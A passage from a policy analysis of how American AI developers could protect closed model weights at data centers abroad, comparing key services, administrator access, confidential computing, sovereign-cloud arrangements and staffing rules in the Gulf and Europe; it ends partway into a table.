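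Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own service, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there can grant themselves permission to decrypt the model. A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, perhaps in another country. The developer must then protect the keys, secure the connection and check attestations correctly, which are all hard to engineer.

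The remaining option is to put the key service inside the protected environment where the model runs, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. At a foreign site, this would put the key in the host's country, which seems to conflict with keeping keys at home. The developer might also lose its ability to refuse key releases remotely.

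For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs it. This could work at a small site whose servers rarely restart, but in a cluster where hardware fails every day, the service would seldom be offline for long.

### Kinds of administrator access

A company can hold some administrator accounts at a site without holding the others. The accounts with the widest reach belong to the cloud management layer, the consoles an operator uses to create, move and delete customers' machines. Even if a cloud company bars its staff from logging in to a customer's machine, they may still be able to use these consoles to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security rules. Duplicating the machine copies only encrypted disks, but changing the rules could expose the weights if the same consoles also control the encryption key service.

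The baseboard management controller, on the server's main board, runs below the operating system. Whoever installs the servers normally creates its first accounts, so a lab that takes over rented machines has to find out whether the owner kept an account. Operators usually connect these controllers to a separate management network, and IAPS lists such networks among the routes by which weights could leave a site.

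Firmware, the low-level software inside each component, needs regular updates. The manufacturer usually writes and signs them, and the operator installs them. Attestation gives the developer some control over them, because the developer can refuse to release the key to a server with firmware it hasn't approved. The developer then has to review each new version promptly, or updated servers won't be able to load the model.

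Manufacturers also offer remote support. Their engineers may log in from another country or ask the operator for diagnostic files, which can include part of what was in memory when a fault occurred. Operators can switch these tools off while a model is running, but this makes faults harder to diagnose.

Most operators also keep emergency accounts for when the normal login system fails. These accounts bypass the usual approvals, so careful companies lock the passwords away and investigate every use. A site abroad may particularly need them, because if its login service is in the United States and the connection breaks, someone local must be able to restart the machines.

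Requiring approval from two people makes any of these accounts harder to misuse. One employee requests access, another grants it, and the permission expires when the job is done. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes a similar system at OpenAI, in which staff get time-limited access with as few permissions as possible and several people must approve changes to infrastructure. The article covers OpenAI's research systems, not a customer site in another country. The method works best when the two people have different employers. At a host-operated site, two of the host's employees could approve anything their manager ordered, unless the lab insisted on approving requests itself.

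Logs record who used which account and what they did. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service, so that the developer can trace improper decryption. On a large campus, one improper key release could easily go unnoticed among thousands of normal ones, so someone has to compare the log with the list of servers that should be running. Even a complete log of key releases would not show an administrator reading the memory of a server that already had the key.

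### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor and the AI chips create a protected environment that the machine's operating system and administrators can't look into. Under Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a design for running closed models on a customer's premises, the operator launches the service and keeps it available but has no access to readable weights, keys or decrypted memory. The operator can still switch off the machine or block its network. Nvidia does not promise protection against physical attack or a compromised administrator of the key service. Published research has found limits to these protections when an attacker has physical access to the hardware. According to *CloakLM*, the chips restrict access to the weights in their memory but do not encrypt them there. The paper also says that confidential computing adds roughly 10–20% to response times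 and that most inference runs without it.

### Three ways to divide the roles

An American cloud company can run the machines in a building that the host owns, as AWS offers to do under the name AI Factories. AWS allows only its own personnel to operate the equipment, and says that even they cannot log in to the underlying servers or read customers' data in memory. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified AWS's design. The building's owner controls the doors and the power but needs no account on the machines. A lab that places its model there still has to trust the American operator.

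A US lab could instead rent machines that a host company operates. The National reported that Humain plans 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, which might be an arrangement of this kind. The lab can install its own software and keep the encryption keys in the United States. But the host controls the management controllers, firmware, storage and network unless the contract transfers them, and its technicians repair the servers. Without confidential computing, administrator accounts on some of these systems could be used to reach the loaded weights.

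A host company can also run a licensed copy itself, perhaps to serve its own government. If the host receives the model as a readable file, the developer can rely only on the contract. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes an alternative in which the developer ships an encrypted model and a secured software image. The host launches the image, and the key service releases the decryption key only after attestation. Once the license expired, the developer could refuse to release the key for new launches.

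The tradeoff is that under this design, as Nvidia explains, the developer doesn't see what users ask or what the model answers. It could keep the weights secret and still not know that someone was using the model to plan cyberattacks.

The table applies the same steps to all three cases. A "plain license" is one that gives the host a readable file.

| Step | US operator in a host-owned building | US lab on host-operated machines | Host company with a licensed copy |
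|---|---|---|---|
| File in storage | US operator can copy the encrypted file | Host can copy the encrypted file | Host can copy the encrypted file, or read it under a plain license |
| Server proves its identity | Weights still unreadable; US operator controls the server | Weights still unreadable; lab approves the software, host controls the server | Weights still unreadable if the developer requires proof; a plain license may skip this step |
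| Key release | US operator or lab, whichever runs the key service | Lab, if it runs the key service | Developer or an independent key service; no key needed under a plain license |
| Weights in memory on an ordinary server | US operator's administrators can read them | Lab's administrators can read them, and probably the host's | Host's administrators can read them |
| Weights in memory with confidential computing | Operator's accounts should not reveal them; physical access remains a risk | Host's accounts should not reveal them; physical access remains a risk | Host's accounts should not reveal them; physical access remains a risk |
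| Maintenance | US operator's staff have the closest access | Host's staff have the closest access | Host's staff have the closest access |

Confidential computing helps most when the host's staff operate the machines. But those staff also handle the hardware every day, and the technology is weakest against people with physical access. A lab that rents from a host company may therefore want its own technicians to do repairs, even if it trusts the encryption.

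### What is public about Stargate UAE

Public information about Stargate UAE covers only the companies' roles and general security principles. An Abu Dhabi Media Office statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* says Cisco will offer "zero-trust security", which checks each user and device instead of trusting everything inside the network. OpenAI promises the same approach for its partner countries.

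OpenAI has also proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the chip and allowing only authorized chips to decrypt them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions a team that works on key management and confidential computing for AI chips. OpenAI therefore seems to have the expertise to build such a system, but neither source says whether it has done so in Abu Dhabi.

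The partners do not appear to have disclosed where the key service is, whether the servers use confidential computing, or who holds the emergency accounts. It is also unclear whether G42 keeps an account on the management controllers. In October 2025 Chavez found no security contract at Stargate UAE comparable to the one between Microsoft and G42. He expected export licenses for the UAE to require logging, audits, and inspection rights for the United States. Those conditions may not apply to chips delivered under the July 2026 rule that allows exports without a license.

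### What is public about Microsoft in the UAE

Microsoft runs Azure in the UAE, so it presumably holds the cloud management accounts there. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report, says that Microsoft and G42, then new partners, had yet to work out how to protect model weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that weights could not be encrypted while in use and that promising solutions were at least a year away.

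Confidential computing has since become available. By June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed Azure among the major clouds that offered it and Nvidia's H100 among the chips that supported it. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it uses confidential computing in the UAE. Some of its older chips there probably don't support it. Its first licensed stock consisted of A100, H100 and H200 chips, and *CloakLM* describes confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which do not include the A100.

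In the same account of its UAE investment, Microsoft wrote that it was using its chips in the country to "provide access" to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Taken literally, this means that the weights of closed models from several American developers were already in the UAE in 2025, but the phrase could also cover applications that run there and send requests to a model elsewhere. Microsoft described the safeguards attached to its September 2025 licenses as "updated and stringent" without listing them. There is no public information about where the keys are held or whether G42's technicians have maintenance accounts.

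### What is public about Humain

The published terms for AWS AI Factories are the clearest public statement about administrator access for any of these projects, but they are general product terms, and Humain's contract could differ. Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure* places the AI Zone in a "HUMAIN-operated data centre". If the terms apply there, Humain's staff may run the building but not AWS's machines. AWS can agree to nationality or security clearance requirements for local staff, but it has not said whether Humain asked for any.

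Humain does not appear to have published anything about keys or accounts on the machines it runs itself. It probably holds all the administrator accounts, since no American company has a role in operating those machines. In September 2026, The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* reported that Humain would host open-weight models from Reflection AI, an American lab. Humain needs no secret key to run those models. The companies were also exploring customized models and a deal for computing capacity. If Reflection trained new models on Humain's machines, unreleased weights could end up on servers that Humain administers.

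## Can a locally operated sovereign cloud divide custody safely?

A US company can also supply the cloud software and have a company in the host country run it. In this arrangement, called a partner-operated sovereign cloud, the local company employs the administrators, installs the updates and is subject to its own country's courts. Microsoft and Google have helped set up such clouds in Europe, and Microsoft and Amazon have worked through local licensees in China for about a decade. For control of model weights, the arrangement is closer to a host-operated site than a US-operated one, because the local company holds the administrator accounts.

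European governments want these clouds largely because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. The law covers data that a company holds or controls, so these clouds are designed to keep the supplier out of the machines so that it has no data to hand over.

### How S3NS runs Google's software

The best-documented example is S3NS, a French company controlled by Thales, a defense and technology group about a quarter owned by the French state. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, puts Google's stake in S3NS at about 20%. The company's CRYPT3NS product adds encryption to Google's ordinary regions. Its main product, PREMI3NS, is a separate cloud with its own Google infrastructure, which only S3NS operates. In December 2025, PREMI3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a French security qualification whose 276 requirements include protection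 against foreign laws. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* calls the autonomous operation of a Google Cloud region a world first, so the arrangement has a short track record.

Google delivers each new service to S3NS's machines. Before customers can use it, S3NS trains its staff, assesses the service's security and takes it through qualification by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. According to Patience, this process used to take about six months, and S3NS now expects it to take about one. Abilian, a French software company, reports in a scorecard that S3NS also quarantines and checks each update before installing it, with less time for testing when a fix is urgent.

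Google's staff have no access to PREMI3NS. S3NS employees in France administer everything, and customers can keep their encryption keys outside the cloud. But an ordinary server has to decrypt whatever it is processing, so Abilian seems too generous in giving S3NS full marks for being unable to read the data. Confidential virtual machines, which are meant to hide data during processing, were still awaiting qualification in March 2026.

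If Google withdrew, S3NS would stop receiving new services and fixes. Abilian expects, with low confidence, that S3NS could keep running the last version it had approved for a while. The software would gradually become outdated, and S3NS might struggle to repair serious flaws in code that Google wrote.

Customers see a cloud's ability to keep working after its supplier leaves as a strength, but a developer might not, because the cloud can also keep running the supplier's models.

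### Bleu and Delos

Microsoft calls its version of the arrangement National Partner Clouds and describes them as "independently owned and operated". Bleu, a joint venture of the telecom company Orange and the IT services firm Capgemini, runs Azure and Microsoft 365 in France. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported that Bleu opened for general use in October 2026 with several dozen services and planned about a hundred by the end of the year. Bleu needs the SecNumCloud security visa to count as a trusted cloud under French government policy. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* expected approval in the first half of 2026, but it is unclear whether Bleu has received it.

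According to Converge Digest, Orange's business division reviewed more than 400 applications and began moving 70% of its internal systems to Bleu, but it chose its own Cloud Avenue for critical data. Bleu did not have its qualification at that point, so the choice may not be permanent. Abilian notes in a separate scorecard that Bleu still depends on Microsoft for its core software and updates.

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, is meant to run Azure for Germany's public sector. In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP announced plans to offer OpenAI's models to German government employees through Delos, starting in 2026. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* reported that SAP would begin with 4,000 AI chips in Germany. It also raised the objection that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to reach data on a cloud based on Azure. This objection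 is stronger if Microsoft's engineers can log in than if only Delos staff can.

The plan matters for custody because it could put a closed American model on machines that a local company operates. The companies did not explicitly say that the models would run inside Delos, but SAP would have little reason to install thousands of chips for this service if every request went to servers elsewhere. If each copy of a model occupied eight chips, the 4,000 chips in the first installation could hold 500 readable copies.

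As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether Delos had opened. An undated SAP product page lists its services for the German public sector as "available soon", and neither SAP nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed that the joint service has started.

### Core42 and Amazon keep an American operator

Core42, G42's cloud company, sells a Sovereign Public Cloud in the UAE that has a similar name but a different structure. Microsoft runs Azure, and Core42 adds an application called Insight, which Microsoft describes as a library of policies based on UAE regulations, with continuous monitoring and alerts. A tool like this can, for example, flag or block a customer's attempt to store a file outside the permitted region. Core42 advertises the full range of Azure services, hosted in Azure's UAE regions.

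The product is in wide official use. Abu Dhabi's government has a multiyear agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud that can handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to Microsoft (2025). Gulf News' *Finally, a solution to the innovation-control trade-off challenge posed by AI*, a promotional article, puts the product's customers at more than 50.

Insight gives Core42 some control over how customers configure their part of the cloud. It does not by itself give Core42 an account on the underlying servers, so Microsoft presumably keeps custody of any closed models it runs there. btw.media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* warns that even customers can't tell from a compliance dashboard who has emergency access or which route support engineers use. It also mentions Core42's private cloud for more highly classified information. If Core42 ran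 that cloud's servers itself, a model on them would be much less protected than one on Azure.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud resembles a locally operated cloud but has no local partner. Amazon opened it in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 and runs it with staff based in the EU. Constellation Research's *SAP fleshes out EU digital sovereignty push with OpenAI, AWS* describes it as separate from other AWS regions and independent of infrastructure outside the EU. Amazon can load its own models there without giving another company access to them. An outside lab would depend on Amazon, as it would in an American AWS region, but the staff with logins would be subject to European law. Critics in Europe object that US authorities can still pressure Amazon because it is an American company, though for a developer in San Francisco that is more of an advantage.

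### The China licensees

China required this separation long before Europeans asked for it. Only locally licensed companies may operate public clouds in China. The Chinese company 21Vianet has run Azure there since 2014, and Sinnet and NWCD run Amazon's regions in Beijing and Ningxia. Customers need accounts separate from those they use elsewhere. In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy Amazon's physical equipment in Beijing for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million at the time, while Amazon kept the intellectual property in its software, which is easy to copy.

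American developers did not treat these clouds as a normal place for closed models. When OpenAI blocked direct access from China in mid-2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Azure regions outside China, so the weights stayed outside the country. Amazon's main service for closed models, Bedrock, does not appear to have been available in its Chinese regions as of 2025, though customers there could still run open models themselves.

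The precedent is weaker evidence about custody than it appears. US export controls kept the best AI chips out of China, Chinese rules require approval for public AI services, and OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China from their supported countries. Any of these could have kept the models out, even without concerns about the licensees' administrators.

### Protecting the data and protecting the weights

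S3NS trusts its own staff and treats Google, and any government that can give Google orders, as a possible intruder. A lab that places a closed model in a foreign cloud trusts its own staff and perhaps the American supplier, but has to treat the local operator, or the government that can compel that operator, as the possible intruder.

If Google installed Gemini, its closed model, in PREMI3NS on the present terms, it could not log in to check who was reading the AI servers' memory, and it could not erase the weights if it became suspicious. S3NS's administrators would control the management consoles, the storage and the controllers on the server boards. Its security team would receive the model's software in quarantine and could study it before anyone used it. S3NS's managers told Patience that they would reject data requests from foreign authorities, and they might also reject an American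 order to return or delete a model.

Each of these features protects a French hospital's records from the United States. But they also remove the party with the strongest reason to guard the model weights and leave the local operator in charge. Customer-held keys protect only the customer's files, so the developer would need its own key service for the weights, and an isolated cloud makes that service hard to run from abroad.

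Many of the precautions, such as guards, separate networks, staff checks and outside audits, help protect both sides from Chinese or Russian hackers. Thales also has long experience with military secrets, so PREMI3NS may well be harder to break into than an ordinary commercial cloud region. A developer that fears China much more than France could reasonably prefer it. That preference would be harder to justify for a G42-operated cloud, given how close G42 is to the Emirati state.

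Software arrives late, so the weights are from older models that are less worth stealing. This gives them some accidental protection, which will shrink if S3NS cuts the delay to a month.

### Which models the clouds offer

In March 2026, PREMI3NS customers could rent Nvidia H100 chips and install models themselves. S3NS planned to add a catalog of models in the second half of the year, with only open models at first. Gemini would come at an unspecified later date, according to Patience. Abilian points out that the timing is up to Google.

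Microsoft's Azure Local, a version of its cloud for a customer's own data center, shows a similar pattern. *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (Microsoft, 2026) says that customers can choose models from a catalog or bring their own, and in some configurations run them without any connection to Microsoft. Microsoft's examples of models for Azure Local hardware are GPT OSS, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral NeMo and Llama 4 Maverick. All four have downloadable weights, and DeepSeek-V3 comes from a Chinese lab. A July 2026 agreement between Microsoft and the French lab Mistral also covers fully disconnected use, according to cloudmagazin (2026). A European lab may accept these clouds more readily because it and the local operator are subject to similar laws.

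| Cloud | Who runs the machines | Closed American models | Where they run | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS PREMI3NS, France | S3NS | Gemini promised, no date | Inside, if it arrives | Open to customers, model catalog due in late 2026 |
| Bleu, France | Bleu | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Open to customers since October 2026 |
| Delos, Germany | Delos, as planned | OpenAI's models planned | Probably inside | Launch unconfirmed |
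| Core42 Sovereign Public Cloud, UAE | Microsoft | Those available through Azure | May differ by model | Open to customers |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Germany | Amazon | Amazon's own are the easiest to place | Inside, for models Amazon hosts there | Open to customers |
| Azure in China | 21Vianet | OpenAI's, for eligible customers (2024) | Outside China | Open to customers |
| AWS in China | Sinnet and NWCD | None known (2025) | Not applicable | Open to customers |

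So far, there is no clear case of a closed American frontier model running in a cloud whose administrators all work for a local company. This may be because developers are reluctant to give such companies access to their weights. It could also be because a new cloud usually starts with storage and databases, and each AI service then has to pass qualification.

Google's other products also make it unlikely that the risk of theft is the only reason Gemini is missing from S3NS. Since August 2025, Google has offered Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a customer's own building with no outside connection. Google uses confidential computing there to protect the model, but it still accepts some risk to closed weights on machines outside its own data centers. Delos will be a better test, because OpenAI would be trusting a cloud that neither it nor Microsoft operates.

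### A developer's enclave inside a local cloud

One way to satisfy both sides would be to give the developer a small cloud within the local one. The local company would supply the building, run the ordinary services and hold the customers' data. The developer, or an American cloud company acting for it, would hold the administrator accounts and the model's keys on a separate group of AI servers. Customers' applications would send encrypted requests to those servers and receive encrypted answers.

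Separate accounts alone would leave an American company running machines that process European data, which is the problem a sovereign cloud is meant to avoid. The servers would therefore also need confidential computing that hides the requests from the developer's staff and the weights from the local technicians. The developer and the local operator would both have to approve the software, and customers and the developer would check a server's attestation before sending it anything.

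Parts of this design are already on sale. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines are now generally available on Azure Local. Microsoft is also introducing Data Guardian, under which a European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' systems in Europe. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a record of those logins that nobody can alter without detection, and an option for customers to keep the master key on their own hardware. A developer could ask for the same in reverse, with its own staff approving every local login to the model's servers. The staff would need the power to block a login beforehand, because a log would reveal copying only after it had happened.

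Physical access is still the most obvious weakness, because the local company's technicians would be in the building every day. The developer could send its own repair staff, but the host built the cloud to keep foreigners out.

Auditors might also resist, because ANSSI's qualification depends on examining how a service works, and a sealed group of servers controlled by an American company would be difficult to approve. The auditors could inspect the source code without seeing the weights, which might be enough. But every update would need both parties' consent, and either could delay an urgent repair.

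European critics also doubt that technical separation solves the legal problem. In *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, Ducellier (2026) argued that Microsoft's on-site AI products improve resilience but leave customers exposed to American law. He considered Bleu the only sovereign option. The same objection would apply more strongly to an enclave run by an American lab.

The hardest disagreement is over who can switch the model off. If the key service is in the United States, the developer can prevent the model from restarting after a theft or a broken contract. But the US government could also order the developer to do this for political reasons, and European buyers saw how suddenly that can happen with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. If the key is inside the local cloud, the host is safe from such an order, but the developer can't switch off its model.

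An expiring key could narrow the gap between what the host and the developer need. The developer might authorize the servers for 90 days at a time, so that a dispute would not cut off a hospital overnight but the model would eventually stop without renewal. The host would have to accept depending on regular renewal from abroad, and the developer would have to trust the sealed hardware for up to 90 days while the local operator controlled the building.

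## Who may work inside, and what do nationality rules and hiring quotas change?

People have to guard the building and repair the machines day and night, however a contract divides the keys and accounts. At Gulf sites, many of these workers will probably be neither American nor citizens of the host country, since foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population and most of Saudi Arabia's private-sector workforce. US officials have mainly tried to keep Chinese nationals out, while the host governments want jobs for their own citizens.

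### What each job can reach

| Job | What the person can reach | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Doors, visitor lists, spare keys | Let someone in |
| Electrician | Switchgear, generators, power lines to the racks | Stop the servers, but not read them |
| Cooling technician | Pumps and pipes, often up to the servers | Use routine work as cover to approach the machines |
| Network technician | Fiber cables, switches | Attach a device that copies traffic, which should be encrypted |
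| Server technician | Boards, drives and ports | Add hardware or take parts away |
| Cloud engineer | Management consoles | Possibly copy a loaded model |
| Security staff | Cameras, badge system, logs | Approve an exception or erase the evidence of one |

Cooling technicians now work closer to the machines than they used to, because liquid-cooled systems such as Nvidia's GB300 run coolant through the servers. Cloud engineers can do the most damage, and they may never enter the building because they can log in from another country.

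Screening needs to cover outside contractors as well as permanent employees, because contractors also handle the equipment. Shah and Feldman warn that a technician with regular access could get around keycard doors, cameras and access logs. They suggest that US regulators set standards for screening data center staff, but note that those regulators lack jurisdiction over most sites abroad.

No staffing figure for Stargate UAE appears to be public, but American sites give an idea of the scale. Microsoft said in September 2025 that its first large AI data center in Wisconsin would employ about 500 people full time, rising to about 800 with a second one. Meta expected more than 500 permanent jobs at its multi-gigawatt campus in Louisiana. Construction crews are several times larger, and they have access to the building before it has alarms.

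Only some of these employees work near the servers, but staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks (168 hours in a week ÷ 40), before accounting for holidays and sick leave. Keeping 20 server technicians on duty at all times would take at least 84 people.

### Who the US conditions keep out

Semafor reported that G42 bans Chinese nationals from working at its data centers. The US may have demanded the ban, or G42 may have chosen it as a way to meet a broader US demand. G42's license conditions are unpublished, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

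According to press reports, Microsoft's 2024 license for the UAE required it to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone working for an organization based in China. The embargo list includes Lebanon and Sudan, whose citizens have long worked in the Gulf in large numbers. A condition like this can disqualify a Lebanese network engineer who has lived in Abu Dhabi since childhood.

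Neither exclusion is aimed at the host. Neither would bar an Emirati technician, or an Indian or Filipino one whose residence permit depends on the Emirati authorities. The rules reduce the risk that China will place an agent inside, but they don't reduce the host government's influence over the staff.

### Does export law restrict who sees the weights?

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, quoted in Harvard Law Review, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. A similar rule covers releases in other countries. If an American company showed controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in Abu Dhabi, it could need the same license as it would to send them to China.

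Working near a chip is different from receiving the technology behind it. BIS has explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of technology, so an electrician who walks past a rack probably receives none. A technician who swaps a faulty board learns little about how to design one. The government also makes exceptions for foreign staff. As of June 2026, the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, exempted deemed exports from one set of controls on chipmaking equipment and its technology.

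Weights fit the rule better, because a person who can read them has received the technology itself. Harvard Law Review calls access to weights "probably a technology release". But a release needs a license only if some rule requires one for that technology and that person. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for the largest closed models, though it exempted at least some deemed exports, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That rule is now formally gone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control category for weights on November 19, 2026.

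A US lab can ordinarily give an Emirati or Indian engineer read access to its model weights without asking the Commerce Department for permission. The law restricts some chip know-how more tightly than finished models.

Remote administrators are a harder case. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export as long as the user can't download the software and receives no code or controlled technology. An ordinary customer meets these conditions, but an administrator whose account can copy the weights may not.

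The US government can also impose a nationality rule overnight, as it did with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown reported that Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license until two weeks later, when the Commerce Department exempted them and the foreign employees of selected partners for Mythos 5. A similar order for a Gulf site could disqualify most of its local staff at once.

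### Hiring quotas for citizens

Emiratization is the UAE's policy of moving its citizens into private-sector jobs. Under a schedule the labor ministry set in 2022, companies with at least 50 employees must raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to 10% by the end of 2026. A company that falls short pays a monthly charge for each Emirati it should have employed but didn't. The charge began at 6,000 dirhams and rises to 10,000 (about $2,700) in 2026. Companies with 20 to 49 employees in certain sectors, including information and communications, had to employ two Emiratis by the end of 2025.

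The quota does not apply to companies registered in free zones, which are special districts with their own business rules. Data center companies don't appear to have a separate exemption. None of the partners at Stargate UAE has said which legal entity will employ the site's staff, so it is unclear whether the quota applies there.

Even if it does, it wouldn't force an operator to put Emiratis near the servers. Take a company with 300 skilled employees in the UAE:

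- 300 × 10% = 30 Emiratis
- 30 × 120,000 dirhams a year = 3.6 million dirhams, or about $980,000, if it hired none

The company could fill all 30 positions in sales, finance and planning. It could instead pay the charge, which is tiny compared with Epoch AI's $7.6 billion estimate for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. But hiring no Emiratis would offend the government that controls its permits.

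Saudi Arabia's version, Saudization, covers jobs closer to the machines. The Nitaqat program grades companies by their share of Saudi employees, with thresholds that depend on sector and size. A company in the lowest grade cannot get new work visas, which would hurt a site that relies on foreign specialists more than a fine would. The labor ministry also sets quotas for particular occupations. Its 2021 rule required Saudis to fill 25% of communications and IT jobs at companies with at least five such workers, and by the end of 2025 the quota for engineering jobs was 30%. Saudi law has long reserved private guard jobs for Saudis.

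If an operator in Riyadh employed 40 IT specialists, 10 would have to be Saudi. The operator could still assign those 10 to work that doesn't involve the AI servers. Engineers who log in from Virginia would not count toward the 40 because they aren't employed in the kingdom, so the quota gives companies a modest reason to run the servers remotely. Saudi Arabia has advertised looser rules on foreign staff in its special economic zones, one of which is for cloud computing. It is unclear whether the AI Zone that AWS and Humain plan in Riyadh is legally a special economic zone.

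The American exclusions and the local quotas are compatible as they stand, because a Saudi technician can satisfy both. They would conflict if Washington or a lab insisted on an all-American staff. That policy would cost money in the UAE and could break the law in Saudi Arabia unless the operator had an exemption.

### Why a security clearance does not transfer

A US security clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information. Investigators check the person's criminal, financial and employment records, and may interview former colleagues and neighbors. Lying on the application is a federal crime. Normally only US citizens qualify, and only if a government agency needs their work. The weights of a commercial model aren't normally classified, so a lab can't request a clearance for someone just because they will guard its servers, though it can hire people who already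 hold one.

Very little of this process works for a technician in Abu Dhabi. The police and bank records are in the UAE, or in India or Pakistan if the technician recently moved from there, and American investigators can't compel anyone in those countries to hand them over. The Emirati authorities could do the check instead. They would look for criminals and foreign spies, but they would hardly reject an applicant for being willing to help Emirati intelligence.

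The threat of punishment is also weaker, because the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the UAE's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Emirati citizens also have legal duties to the state, including military service for men since 2014. If a security agency ordered an Emirati technician to attach a device to a server, refusing could be a crime. A foreign technician who refused could lose the right to live in the country.

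### Does citizenship predict betrayal?

Some of the most damaging spies against the United States were citizens with clearances. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia on and off for two decades. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, made a similar point about companies, telling ProPublica that he saw no "extra threat" from employees in other countries. Microsoft told the outlet that it treats anyone with access to its live systems as a possible risk, regardless of location or role.

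The spy cases show that vetting can fail, but they don't show that citizenship is irrelevant, because almost everyone with access to those secrets was American. Citizenship is probably a poor guide for choosing between two applicants. But a government can also coerce anyone within its reach, including people who don't want to betray their employer, so where employees and their families live may matter more than their citizenship. The Emirati state can more easily pressure an American settled in Abu Dhabi than an Emirati settled in Seattle. Requiring American staff therefore protects the weights less than it seems to if those staff live permanently in the host country.

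### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented attempt to split work by nationality was on the Pentagon's cloud, where it lasted nearly a decade. The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. But Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China, and one of its managers told ProPublica that staffing the work with Americans would have made the cloud too expensive. Around 2016 the company began using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed commands on behalf of foreign engineers.

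ProPublica revealed the escort arrangement in July 2025. An engineer in China opened a request, an escort in the United States accepted it, and the two met in a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. The arrangement covered data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month.

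Microsoft's escorts often couldn't understand what they were typing. One job advertisement, with pay starting at $18 an hour, listed a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as desirable. Erickson, who had worked on the system, conceded that escorts would not notice a harmful script with an innocent name such as "fix_servers.sh". NIST's guidelines for maintenance by uncleared people already called for "technically qualified" escorts, but Microsoft used escorts who often lacked the skills to supervise the work effectively.

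Oversight also failed. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but ProPublica later found that the company's 2025 security plan mentioned neither its China-based operations nor foreign engineers. A former contractor had warned the government in 2024, but the inspector general's office at the responsible agency closed the case after a preliminary analysis.

There is no public evidence that an engineer used the system to attack the Pentagon. Microsoft's defenders pointed out that the engineers had no direct access and that logs recorded the work. A former vice president who had helped design the system called the remaining risk "minimal". But logs help only if a reviewer can recognize a harmful command. One escort expected someone to catch a malicious update eventually, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before the update did damage.

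Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon systems that July. ProPublica reported that in August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an investigation and an outside audit. New Pentagon rules in September, also reported by ProPublica, limited the work to personnel from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts must understand the technology they supervise, and logs must record the escort and the person escorted, their countries of origin and each command. The Pentagon thus kept the escort model but tightened its requirements. By the end of 2025 it had not published the results of its investigation or the audit.

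Congress then wrote the ban into the defense law of December 2025, but accounts differ on whom it excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) and ProPublica describe a ban on people located in certain countries, which would exclude an American in Shanghai. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when Americans supervise them, which would exclude a Chinese citizen in Seattle.

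Microsoft has since cut its cloud staff in China further. Feng (2026) reported an estimated 200 to 400 layoffs in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*. Employees linked the layoffs to data rules in both countries rather than to the escort affair.

### Three ways to staff a site

A lab that wanted to protect its weights at a Gulf campus could choose one of three basic plans, or use different plans in different rooms.

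| Plan | Main advantage | Main weakness | Cost and local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
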